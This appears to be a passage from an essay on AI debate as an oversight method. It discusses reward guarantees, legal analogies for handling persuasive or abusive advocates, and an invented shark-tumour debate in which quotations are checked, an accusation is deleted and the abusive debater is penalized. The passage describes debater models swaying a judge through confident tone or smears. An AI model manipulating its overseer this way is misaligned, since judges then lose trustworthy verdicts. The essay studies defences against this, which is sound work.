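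The protocol also has practical drawbacks. Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of claims in each step, so Alice can make only a few at a time. An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where ρ measures how fragile the argument is and d is its depth. With ρ = 4, as in the drug example, and a depth of three, the guaranteed reward is 1/256, which may be too weak a signal to train on.

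A July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the earlier version's definition of stability. The result is mathematical and assumes that the judge decides the last claim correctly. If a confident tone sways the judge even on that claim, the guarantee no longer holds.

### What courts do about persuasive lawyers

Trial judges commonly tell jurors that what the lawyers say is not evidence. An AI debate could have a similar rule, under which the judge uses a speech only as a guide to quotations, calculations or test results and disregards a speech that cites none.

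Instructions like this don't always work. In the experiment on insinuating questions, upholding an objection didn't protect the expert's credibility, though that was a ruling on one question, not a general instruction about lawyers. Removing inadmissible material before the judge reads the debate should be more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it, and it is easier to do with a transcript than in a courtroom.

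Courts can also punish misconduct, but this may harm people with good cases. The Supreme Court of Utah refused to consider a claim because the brief was abusive, and someone may have lost a case they deserved to win. The example doesn't show whether such sanctions make other lawyers more civil.

If a debater is abusive but has the right answer, an AI developer can reduce its reward and still accept the answer. Such penalties may also deter AI debaters more reliably than they deter lawyers, because training can apply them in thousands of debates.

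### One dispute under a combined procedure

The following debate is invented to illustrate these measures, which nobody has tested together. Debater A argues that sharks can get cancer, quotes a laboratory report describing a malignant tumour in a shark, and gives the claim a 95% probability. Debater B says the growth was harmless, gives that claim a 70% probability, and adds that A is a fraud who knows the growth was harmless.

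A program confirms that A's quotation matches the report. Another program deletes the accusation containing the word "fraud" and subtracts 0.10 from B's reward. A third rewrites both speeches in the same plain style without changing the probabilities. Each debater then confirms that its claims haven't changed.

The judge then only has to decide whether the laboratory found that the growth was malignant. Before deciding, it has to open the report and copy out the relevant sentence, which says that the tumour had invaded the surrounding tissue. A harmless growth would not do this. The judge gives A a 90% chance of being right when A's speech comes first and 84% when it comes second, for an average of 87%. A earns 0.87, and B earns 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03.

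The developer tests whether the procedure helps by restoring the original tone to one side's speeches in debates on a sample of questions with known answers. In half of the debates, that side is the one arguing for the correct answer. The more the verdicts change, the more the judge depends on the deletions and rewriting. If they barely change, those steps may not be worth doing with this judge.

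Checking the quotation settles the dispute here because the laboratory's report contains the answer. If the laboratory had called the growth only "suspicious", the judge would again have to decide which debater to believe.
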